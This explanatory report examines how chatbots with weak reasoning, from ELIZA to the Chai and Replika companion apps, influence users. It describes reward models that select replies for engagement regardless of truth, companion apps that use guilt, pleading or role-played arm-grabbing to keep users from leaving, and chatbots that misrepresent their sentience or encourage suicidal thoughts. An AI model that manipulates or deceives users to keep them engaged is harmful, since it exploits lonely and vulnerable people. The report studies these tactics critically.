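# Social influence of charismatic AI personas that lack strong reasoning ability

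## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A chatbot does not have to reason well to affect the people who use it. The oldest evidence comes from ELIZA, which many people regard as the first chatbot. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. ELIZA could not reason. It rearranged the words a person typed and printed them back, mostly as questions, yet some people confided in it. One proposed safeguard against dangerous AI is to limit how capable models become. If a chatbot with little intelligence can still strongly influence people through charm, such a limit might not reduce this kind of influence.

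A persona is the consistent character a chatbot presents. It is charismatic if it draws attention, liking or trust through its manner more than the quality of its reasoning. Social influence is a change the chatbot causes in what people believe, do, feel attached to or spend time on. Capability is how well the model behind the chatbot reasons and performs tasks.

### ELIZA

Weizenbaum (1966) explained the whole method in *ELIZA*. The program scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords; the longest list he had tried held about 50. Each keyword came with templates for cutting up a sentence and rules for putting the pieces back together. In "It seems that you hate me", the keyword "you" triggers a template that looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". This cuts the sentence into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule drops the first piece, swaps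 the pronouns and prints "What makes you think I hate you". The program held no information about hatred, so it would have treated any other verb in that position the same way.

ELIZA also ranked its keywords. "Everybody" ranked above "I", so the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me" could produce a question about who in particular the person had in mind. When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or brought back an earlier remark containing the word "my". Bringing back an earlier remark could seem insightful. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user typed only "Bullies", and the program printed a question about whether this was connected with her boyfriend making her come to the session, which she had mentioned near the start.

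Archive versions of the published 1966 ELIZA dialogue in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) differ from one another, and hand-edited records suggest that someone tidied the text before publication. The program's replies are better supported. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the recovered code, once running again, reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

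Weizenbaum gave his program, ELIZA, the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. According to Weizenbaum, some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The best-known case, however, is his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA and knew it was a program. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room.

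Weizenbaum's concern about ELIZA grew over time. In 1966 he took the program as proof of how easily a computer can create an illusion of understanding, and he warned in the paper *ELIZA* that "a certain danger lurks there". By 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" after very short exposures to the program. He came to believe that people should keep some tasks away from computers even if computers could do them, and he called computerized psychotherapy "an obscene idea", as Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, replied that it would be moral to use programs as psychotherapists if that cured people.

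This evidence is thin. It consists of anecdotes about a handful of people, at least one of them still unidentified, and nobody measured how strong the effect was or how long it lasted. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum never meant to build a chatbot and wanted a platform for studying how people interpret machines. According to the Smithsonian account, however, he set out to show technical capacity. His 1966 paper did propose a proper test, in which ELIZA's performance would be degraded step by step to find the point at which people stop believing in it. This would have tested how much capability the illusion needs, but Weizenbaum never ran the experiment.

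### Two expectations about persuasion

One view is that persuasive power rises with general ability, because a more capable model knows more, anticipates more objections and can better fit its case to the listener. There is evidence that these abilities matter. *Personality and Persuasion*, an essay by Ethan Mollick on One Useful Thing, describes an experiment in which three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was still present three months later. A follow-up study attributed it to relevant facts and evidence tailored to each person's beliefs, with charm playing little part. On this view, weak models should be weak persuaders, and most of the danger lies with future models.

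The opposing view is that a likeable AI without strong reasoning ability could already influence many people. It would not have to win arguments, because several talented people who grew fond of it could supply the skills it lacked. One might introduce it to a politician, another might improve its code, and a third might discredit its critics. Shared trust in the AI could also bring together people who would never otherwise work together, roughly as trust in some human leaders does. The doubtful assumption is that the engineers and officials whose help would matter most would become attached to a chatbot.

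A remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, fits either view. In a social media post on 24 October 2023 (US time), he wrote that he expected "superhuman persuasion" from AI well before AI surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, quoted the same words for Fox News a week after he posted them.

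The post is a forecast about the order of two events, and Altman offered no evidence for it. The forecast does not imply that a weak model can persuade, since an AI that falls short of superhuman general intelligence may still be very able. Persuasion could improve steadily with ability and pass the human level sooner. Two years later Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to the notes to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). That worry is closer to the second view, because persuading people by accident requires no plan.

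### Three claims that often run together

Part of the disagreement comes from treating these statements as one:

- Influence needs little capability.
- Influence does not grow with capability.
- Limiting capability would not reduce the harm.

A chatbot can influence people with little capability, even if more capability would increase its influence. Suppose a company sells a worthless diet supplement through a friendly chatbot, which comes in small, medium and large versions with the same persona. Out of every 100 people who chat with the small version for a week, 4 buy the supplement who would not have bought it otherwise. The figure is 7 for the medium version and 12 for the large one. The small version influences people despite reasoning badly, but the large version produces three times as many extra sales. A capability limit, meaning a rule that keeps models below a set level of computing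 power or ability, would therefore reduce the harm if it kept the company to the small version, because 8 fewer people in every 100 would buy the supplement than with the large one.

Now suppose that the company responds to the rule by training the small version more heavily to please its users, until that version too sells to 12 in 100. The rule has then prevented no sales, even though a larger model would still sell more than a small one with the same training. So showing that influence grows with capability is not enough to show that a limit would work, because the result also depends on what developers do with the models they are still allowed to build.

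Equal sales would not settle the matter either. If all three versions sold to 4 people in 100, a limit might still help, for instance because a larger model could talk its buyers into something worse than a supplement.

ELIZA is evidence only that mild, short-term influence needs little capability. Weizenbaum wrote that people make excuses for a strange reply, but that their image of an intelligent partner may crumble when the excuses pile up and contradict each other. It may take much more capability to keep up an illusion for months than to start one.

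### How a chatbot gets its persona

ELIZA's therapist persona was a script called DOCTOR. Weizenbaum stored it as data outside the main program, so he could change the character without changing the program. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) complain that sixty years of retelling have blurred the distinction between ELIZA and DOCTOR. They found other scripts in the archive, including a mathematics tutor and a parody of Richard Nixon.

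Modern chatbots run on large language models, where the division is less clear. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict how a text continues. Model scale refers mainly to this stage. It covers the model's size, counted in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). To predict novels, interviews and forum arguments, a model has to learn how many kinds of people talk. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how a model behaves, including its tone and persuasiveness. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training draws out and refines one of the characters learned in pre-training, the Assistant. Anthropic's summary, *The persona selection model*, compares the Assistant to a character in a story, whose psychology can be discussed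 just as people discuss Hamlet's. Anthropic is confident that the theory explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it explains everything or will still hold as post-training gets longer.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists several post-training methods, including training on curated example conversations, training against a written specification, and reinforcement learning with a reward model. A reward model is a second model that scores how well candidate replies meet a goal the developer chooses, and the training adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. The goal can be the approval of human raters, a change in somebody's opinion or, as some companion apps have chosen, a longer conversation.

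Such training can strengthen two traits that matter a good deal for influence, warmth and sycophancy. Warmth is a friendly, caring and validating manner. Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A doctor who breaks bad news gently is warm without being sycophantic, but a system that learns from people's ratings can easily pick up both traits, because people reward both. Mollick gives an example from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. When somebody asked for a riddle with the answer 3.145, a private version of Meta's Maverick model gave a long, chatty reply full of emoji and flattery, with a riddle that made no sense. That reply beat a dull but correct answer from a Claude model.

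Developers can also set a persona without training, by placing written instructions ahead of the conversation. Lu and colleagues used only such instructions to have three models play up to 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and an oracle. Memory adds to the effect. The product saves facts about a user and puts them back into the text the model reads, so the character seems to know the person. ELIZA did a crude version of this when it brought up the boyfriend again.

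None of these methods makes the character permanent. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from the default Assistant in emotionally charged conversations. In one, with a simulated user in distress, the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Size and persona, then, come largely from different stages of training, and a developer can change one without changing the other. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this most directly in *Open Character Training*. They trained 11 personas, including a sycophantic one and a "loving" one, into each of three small models with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered prompts in that character, the small model answered the same prompts without the persona, and training pushed the small model towards the larger model's answers and away from its own.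 The small model then wrote 12,000 self-descriptions and dialogues in character and was trained on those too.

After training with the loving persona, the three models became much more alike in manner. The average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Their ability changed much less. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 67.4% to 65.3%, which is within the margin of error, and the other two models changed less. The exception was a deliberately malicious persona, which lowered the same model's score to 53.9%, probably because the persona's instructions called for misleading answers.

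The separation is not perfect. After the researchers made the 7-billion-parameter model loving, its score fell about seven points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but rose ten points on a test of common sense. They ran these benchmarks on only three personas, not including the sycophantic one. Other models judged the character, so the experiment shows that a model's manner can change while its size stays the same, but it does not show how the new manner affects people.

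### What to measure, and against what

Researchers look for influence on people in four places, and a chatbot can score high on one and low on another.

Time spent is the easiest to record. Companies log engagement, which is how long and how often people use a chatbot, and retention, the share of new users who are still using it a given number of days later. Researchers mostly measure attachment with questionnaires, or by how people react when the chatbot changes or disappears. To measure changed opinions, they ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after a conversation, or compare them with people who had no such conversation. Changed actions, such as buying, donating, voting or hurting somebody, matter most and are the hardest to study, because a person who says that a chatbot changed their mind may not act on it. These effects can occur separately. The conspiracy theorists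 who talked to GPT-4 changed their opinions after three rounds of conversation without needing to grow fond of it, and somebody else may spend two hours a night with a companion chatbot without changing how they vote.

The size of an effect is easy to misread when it is reported as a change in odds. Mollick reports a debating experiment in which GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, and the odds of their moving towards its side were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. Odds are the number of people who move divided by the number who do not. If 20 people in 100 would have moved after debating a human, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Raising them by 81.7% gives about 0.45, or 31 people in 100, a difference of 11 percentage points. If only 2 in 100 would have moved, the same increase in odds would add less than 2 percentage points. The difference in percentage points shows how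 many more people in every 100 the chatbot moved.

The figure also needs to come from a fair comparison. If heavy users of a companion app are lonelier than light users, the app may have made them lonely, or lonely people may use it more. In a randomized comparison, researchers assign people by chance to one chatbot, another, or none. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, in loneliness and everything else, so a difference at the end is probably due to the chatbot.

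An experiment to separate capability from charm would need at least four groups: a small plain model, a small warm one, a large plain one and a large warm one. Comparing small and large models that share the same manner shows the effect of size, and comparing plain and warm models of the same size shows the effect of manner. The four groups also show whether warmth has a larger effect in a large model than in a small one. Chatbots on the market seldom allow such clean comparisons, because companies usually change size, training and tone at the same time when they release a new model.

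## Chai: training a small chatbot to keep people talking

Chai Research runs Chai, a companion app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, many of which other users created. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company changed its chatbots' behavior to get people to talk for longer and come back more often, without enlarging the model that wrote the replies. The company tested the changes on its own customers. The model is tiny by current standards, so the paper is a useful test of how little capability a chatbot needs to keep people engaged.

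### Labels from users' behavior

Chai started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower kind of text. The researchers found that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations made the chatbot's replies bland.

They then trained a reward model to estimate whether a reply would engage the user. The smallest version, built on GPT-2, had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-J. It read the end of the conversation and gave each candidate reply a score:

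$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, \text{conversation so far})$$

Here $r_i$ is the chatbot's $i$-th reply, and $y_i$ is 1 if the reply was engaging and 0 if it was not.

The researchers needed many replies labeled 1 or 0 to train the reward model. Other developers had paid contractors to rank replies by hand. Chai took its labels from what users did, which cost almost nothing and produced a dataset of 50 million partial conversations.

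The most important label recorded whether the user kept talking. The researchers marked the last $K$ chatbot replies in a conversation 0 and all the earlier ones 1. If the user left after six replies, $K=1$ marked only the sixth 0, while $K=2$, which worked better, also marked the fifth 0. They also tried marking a reply 0 if the user pressed the app's regenerate button to get a different one. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, so the researchers also tried counting a reply as engaging if it earned enough stars.

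These labels are crude because they ignore why a user leaves or stays. The last reply gets a 0 whether the user left because the chatbot bored her or because she felt better and wanted to sleep. A reply that upsets a user so much that he keeps typing gets a 1.

### Choosing one reply out of four

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can write several different replies to the same message. Chai had GPT-J write four and sent the user the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection, with $N=4$:

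$$r = \underset{r \in \{r^1, \dots, r^N\}}{\operatorname{argmax}} R(r)$$

Suppose a user writes that she has failed her driving test. The replies and scores below are invented.

| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| That's a shame. You can book another one. | 0.58 |
| A driving test is a test of driving. | 0.31 |
| Oh no! I've been thinking about you all morning. What happened? | 0.86 |
| Plenty of people pass the second time. Get some rest tonight. | 0.44 |

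The app sends the third reply. If the scores are accurate, there is an 86% chance that she keeps talking, compared with about 55% if the app had picked one of the four at random. The fourth reply may be the kindest, but it scores lower because it invites her to stop. The third reply is false, because the program has not been thinking about anybody, but the scoring does not penalize falsehood.

GPT-J itself did not change. But generating four candidate replies took four times as much computation as generating one, and discarding the worst of them may make the chatbot more coherent as well as more charming.

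### What the live tests found

Irvine and colleagues relied mainly on two measures. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends in a session:

$$\text{MCL} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{C \in D} |C|$$

$D$ is the set of conversations and $|C|$ is the number of user messages in conversation $C$. Three conversations of 4, 10 and 40 messages have a mean of 18. For retention on day $k$, the formula is:

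$$R(k) = \frac{S(k)}{|G|}$$

$|G|$ is the number of new users in the group and $S(k)$ is the number of them who use the app on day $k$. Chai cared most about day 30.

Chai recorded 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, but about 500 had more than 5,000. Because a few very long conversations can distort the mean, the researchers left out every conversation of more than 100 messages. This made the mean more stable, but it also removed the conversations most likely to show strong attachment.

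For each test, Chai assigned users at random to the plain chatbot or to the same chatbot with a reward model. Tests of conversation length usually lasted twelve hours. Retention tests followed at least 10,000 new users per group for thirty days.

A reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the user would continue made conversations 51% longer. Using ten times as many examples of user behavior added about 11 percentage points to the gain, compared with about 5 for ten times as many parameters in the reward model. One extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

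The thirty-day test compared three reward models, each with 124 million parameters and a different training label.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise still be using the app on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13.

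Longer conversations and better retention did not go together. Predicting whether the user would press the regenerate button barely lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention twice as much as predicting whether the user would continue. People may come back mostly because the chatbot annoys them less. The star rating results fit this explanation. Avoiding one- and two-star replies lengthened conversations by about 10%, while aiming for four stars had no clear effect. Part of Chai's gain may therefore have been an ordinary improvement in quality, with fewer broken or irrelevant replies.

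According to the abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, which "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The largest increase in conversation length in the body of the paper is 54%, and that system also replaced Chai's version of GPT-J with Pygmalion, a version that other developers had fine-tuned. The reward model that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%. The paper also has "X%" in places where a result should be. The best-supported figures when the underlying chatbot stayed the same are therefore conversations about 50% longer in one test and retention about 30% higher in another.

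### Three small models against GPT-3.5

A year later the company compared three small models with a much larger one. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used Pygmalion and Chai's own model, with 6 billion parameters each, and Vicuna, with 13 billion. The larger model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to which the paper attributes 175 billion parameters. (This is not the Lu of *The Assistant Axis*.)

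Blending means picking one of the three small models at random every time the chatbot has to reply. The chosen model reads the whole conversation, including what the other two wrote, and carries on from there. If Vicuna makes a joke, Pygmalion may pick it up in the next reply. The chance of any particular reply is the average of the three models' chances:

$$P(r) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[P_1(r) + P_2(r) + P_3(r)\right]$$

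If the three models would send a certain reply with probabilities of 0.30, 0.06 and 0, the blend sends it with probability 0.12. Only one model runs at a time, so the blend uses no more computation per reply than its members do on average.

The researchers gave each chatbot to a separate group of new users for thirty days. They measured engagement as the share of a group that was active at a given time, and divided it by the share in the Pygmalion group. They did the same with retention, then summarized each series of ratios with a straight line:

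$$\log(\text{ratio on day } k) = a + b \log k$$

The intercept $a$ shows how far ahead of Pygmalion a chatbot starts, and the slope $b$ shows whether its lead grows.

| Chatbot | Engagement, intercept | Engagement, slope | Retention, slope | Computation per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion, 6 billion (baseline) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Chai's model, 6 billion | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
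| Vicuna, 13 billion | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5, 175 billion | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 29.2 |
| Blend of the three small models | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The blend beat GPT-3.5 on engagement, and Lu and colleagues report that it also beat GPT-3.5 on retention. Vicuna had the best retention slope but started well behind the others, with an intercept of −0.4 compared with 0.2 for the blend.

The engagement numbers are useful for ranking the chatbots but for little else. With the blend's values of 1.7 and 2.1, the formula gives its users nearly 3,000 times the engagement of Pygmalion's users on day 20, which cannot be right. The researchers presumably rescaled the values, but the paper doesn't give the scale.

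The computation figures also need care, because they match the ratios of the models' sizes. GPT-3.5's 29.2 is 175 divided by 6, and the blend's 1.4 is the average for the three small models. By these figures, GPT-3.5 needs about 21 times as much computation per reply as the blend. But they leave out the computation the small models used to write several candidate replies and choose among them with a reward model. If the small models wrote four candidates per reply, as in 2023, the blend's figure would be 5.6, and GPT-3.5 would need only about five times as much computation.

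A more serious problem is that the comparison was uneven. Each small model had extra training on conversations and a reward model to select its replies. The paper describes neither for GPT-3.5, which Chai could use only through OpenAI's interface. Any delay in that connection would have put GPT-3.5 at a further disadvantage. A fair test of size would have needed a large model with the same tuning, and Chai did not run such a test.

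Even so, GPT-3.5 had higher engagement than any of the small models individually, although they were tuned for Chai's users and it apparently was not. This is evidence that size helps, or that something else about GPT-3.5 does, such as OpenAI's post-training. Size mattered less among the small models, where Vicuna had more than twice as many parameters as Chai's own model but slightly lower engagement.

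The precision of the comparison is also unclear. The paper gives the size of each group as 5,000 users in one place and at least 10,000 in another, and its table of results has no margins of error.

### What the engagement figures leave out

William Beauchamp, Chai's founder, is an author of both papers, and the company had an interest in showing that its cheap models could compete. Chai released its models, and with the 2023 paper it also released anonymized conversations and labels. Outsiders can therefore examine how the reward models score replies, but they cannot repeat the live tests without Chai's users.

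Neither paper looked at which kinds of reply the reward models picked, but research on other chatbots gives some idea. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people, many of whom had exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and someone who wants a romance with a chatbot may well talk for hours whatever it replies. But a reward model learns from correlations. If the same pattern holds among Chai's users, training for longer conversations would favor declarations of love and claims of consciousness, even though nobody at the company asked for them.

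Engagement is only one kind of influence. Chai's researchers did not measure whether users changed their opinions, felt lonelier or slept less. A person can spend an hour a day on an interactive story and be no worse off than if they had spent it on a novel. The researchers also did not measure harm to the small number of people who might be most at risk, though a Belgian man's death after long conversations with a Chai chatbot became public in 2023. The same method can be used for goals other than engagement, and researchers have since trained reward models to select the most persuasive reply.

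### Chai's larger models

Chai later moved to larger models. In its upgrade timeline, Chai Research dates its move to blends of 24-billion-parameter models to October 2024 and reports a surge in daily users and day-30 retention afterwards. In *CHAI*, a press release carried by 680 The Fan, the company then announced a single 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically for social interaction. That is about five times the size of GPT-J, but less than a fifth of the size Chai had attributed to GPT-3.5.

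The timeline does not separate the effect of size from the effect of training. In August 2024 Chai upgraded all its blends with direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse replies, and in March 2025 it moved to a newer method. Both methods change the chatbot itself, whereas best-of-four only selects from the replies it writes. Chai also introduced a reward model with 13 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as its small 2023 model.

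Chai clearly believes that larger models are good for business. Chai Research's *Applied Research* calls it "well-known" that scaling up language models improves their performance, and adds that only better AI has raised engagement and revenue. Chai had better evidence than almost anyone that a small model can hold people's attention, yet it still chose to pay for larger ones. A limit on model capability would probably have reduced engagement, though Chai's early results suggest that much of it would have remained.

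Chai's audience has grown along with its models. Chai Research's *CHAI SECURES INVESTMENT* reports that daily users rose from 800,000 in January 2024 to 2 million in 2025, and that the average session lengthened from 60 to 90 minutes. It also claims that a blend of ten 24-billion-parameter models gets over 60% more engagement than OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to PRUnderground's *CHAI AI* (2025), another company press release, Chai's users spend almost three times as much time on the app as ChatGPT's users do (196% more). That comparison shows little about the models, since many people open ChatGPT to get a quick answer and leave.

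Chai still aims for engagement. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* describes its model development as "optimizing for user retention", and PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI*, a company release from July 2026, calls the app "designed to be the most engaging social AI". By then Chai had more than $100 million a year in revenue and about 15 staff. The release also announced a new safety system, and Beauchamp said it made this version of the app the safest so far. Apple was reviewing that version for the App Store at the time.

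The most detailed outside account comes from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which questioned Chai about its practices from July to September 2025. In *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai reports that it was still fine-tuning its models on users' conversations, after using classifiers to remove harmful material. It also used a reward model to prevent harmful replies and a "Family Friendly Score" to penalize toxic ones during fine-tuning. A developer can therefore use the same training methods to make a chatbot of any size safer, but the result depends on how heavily harm is weighted against engagement, a weighting the report does not include.

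eSafety did not test the companies' answers independently. It found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, although Chai told the regulator that it passed such messages to a separate model that offered resources and tried to calm the situation. Chai counted 6.5 staff as responsible for trust and safety, including engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on it. Since 8 March 2026 it has not offered free access in Australia, where people now need a paid subscription to chat.

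## Replika and other companion apps: farewell messages and changed personalities

Users' reactions to a changed persona show attachment more clearly than Chai's figures on how long people talk to a chatbot, because a person can chat for hours and hardly care if the chatbot disappears. In February 2023 Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play, and some users reacted as if a partner had left them.

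Replika gives each user a single companion, which paying subscribers can make a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. About half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, the companions tend to pick up a user's slang, humor and even typos, which makes them seem more human.

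### The removal of erotic role-play

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) traces the change in Replika's companions to an order from Italy's data protection authority. On 3 February 2023, the authority told Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka, the company that makes Replika, had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, in every country. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". On Reddit, users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

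On 12 February Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the filters were "here to stay", in a statement quoted in giovanh's blog post *replika your money or your wife* (2023). About six weeks later, on 24 March, Luka let everyone who had signed up before February switch back to the old version.

The companion could still hold a conversation, but these users complained that it no longer returned their affection. Even people on the free plan, who had never had erotic role-play, wrote that their Replika's personality had changed. De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues think users felt the original companion was gone. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and less by memory.

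De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction by collecting 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and using software to label the mood of each. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day after it. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, because people were posting much more, so the share of negative posts is a better measure. That share rose by 11 percentage points. It fell by 1 point over the same dates in 2022 and by 4 points around a different Replika update in June 2023, so the season and the usual complaints about updates are unlikely explanations. The true effect may have been larger, because giovanh reports that the filters were interfering with conversations as early as January, which the study counted as before the change.

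De Freitas's group later extended the analysis to 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT, in a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper covered by the Harvard Gazette (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). It compared the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika, and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT when OpenAI moved users to GPT-5 in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes users' campaign to keep the older GPT-4o. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

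The daily averages in the 2024 paper imply that about a quarter of Replika posts were already negative before the update, roughly twice the later paper's figure for nearly the same weeks. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on how researchers select and label posts. A post containing the word "depressed" also does not establish that the writer has depression, and De Freitas told the Gazette that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average. Outside researchers use such posts partly because the conversations are private. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that a team at Carnegie Mellon University has turned to court documents and simulated users for the same reason.

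### How close users said they felt

The 2024 paper also includes two surveys of Replika users. In the first, 101 people recruited on Reddit rated eight relationships, from a stranger to a close family member, on closeness, support and satisfaction. Replika scored higher than a close friend on all three, and only the family member scored higher than Replika. But these users felt about as close to their colleagues as to the apps and brands they used, and the researchers suspect that the users were more reclusive than most people.

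The second survey asked 120 users, recruited with the help of Replika's chief executive, to imagine losing various things forever. They rated how much they would mourn each loss out of 100, giving 64 to their Replika, 47 to a favorite brand and 75 to a pet. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favorite app as to lose Replika, but to mourn Replika more, which suggests they would feel more than annoyance at losing a useful product. Both surveys drew on people who cared enough to join a Replika community, so they show how strong attachment can get but provide little evidence of how common it is.

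### Replies to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six popular companion apps reply, using 200 farewells for each app. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional appeals to keep the user from leaving.

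| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. It would be 31% if it included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which was the most common tactic. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In about one in eight, the character described physically stopping the user from leaving.

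The audit does not show that anyone at these companies wrote such replies on purpose. A model trained on many novels can imitate how fictional lovers react when a partner leaves, and users wrote many of the characters. Chai, which had openly trained its chatbots to keep people talking, had the lowest rate of the five. The comparison between apps is rough, though, because the researchers picked popular characters at random on three of them, and a jealous boyfriend character will plead more than a history tutor. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

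The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then send a goodbye. Each person got one of six prewritten replies, chosen at random, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
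| Has "one more thing" to say first | 98 | 3.6 | 17.4 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| Asks why the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

All five tactics outperformed the polite goodbye on every measure. The abstract reports an increase of "up to 14×", a ratio that is so large because people who got the polite reply sent almost no messages. The most effective reply kept people for an average of 82 extra seconds. That is a small part of one person's evening, but an app with millions of users would gain that extra time many times a day.

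Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing". Anger explained part of the rise in messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time. People who got the arm-grab wrote about ten words per message, twice as many as the curious participants, and some scolded Jessie. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than for the main result, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could not assign the emotions. Guilt might also matter more after a year with a companion than after 15 minutes.

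The questionnaire didn't cover politeness, which may have mattered as much as anything it did cover. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43%, the person answered politely. When Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back after 8 p.m.

These tactics may hurt the companies that use them. In the group's last experiment, the same replies made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive replies caused the strongest reactions. Similarly, in Chai's tests, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most was not the one that brought the most people back.

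### Loneliness and well-being

In an earlier experiment by the same research group, participants talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas and colleagues report that the conversations eased loneliness, largely because people felt heard. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI companionship I: psychological impacts* cites research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. These experiments are good evidence of short-term relief, but a week is too short to show whether people with an AI companion stop calling their friends.

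Most of the evidence on longer use comes from surveys. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a site where people chat with characters that other users have made. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their favorite chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". The study measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions about matters such as loneliness, mood and satisfaction with life.

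People who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being, and the gap was wider among those who were more willing to tell chatbots personal things. The researchers estimated

$$W = 4.43 - 0.28\,C + 0.08\,D - 0.38\,(C \times D) + \text{other factors}$$

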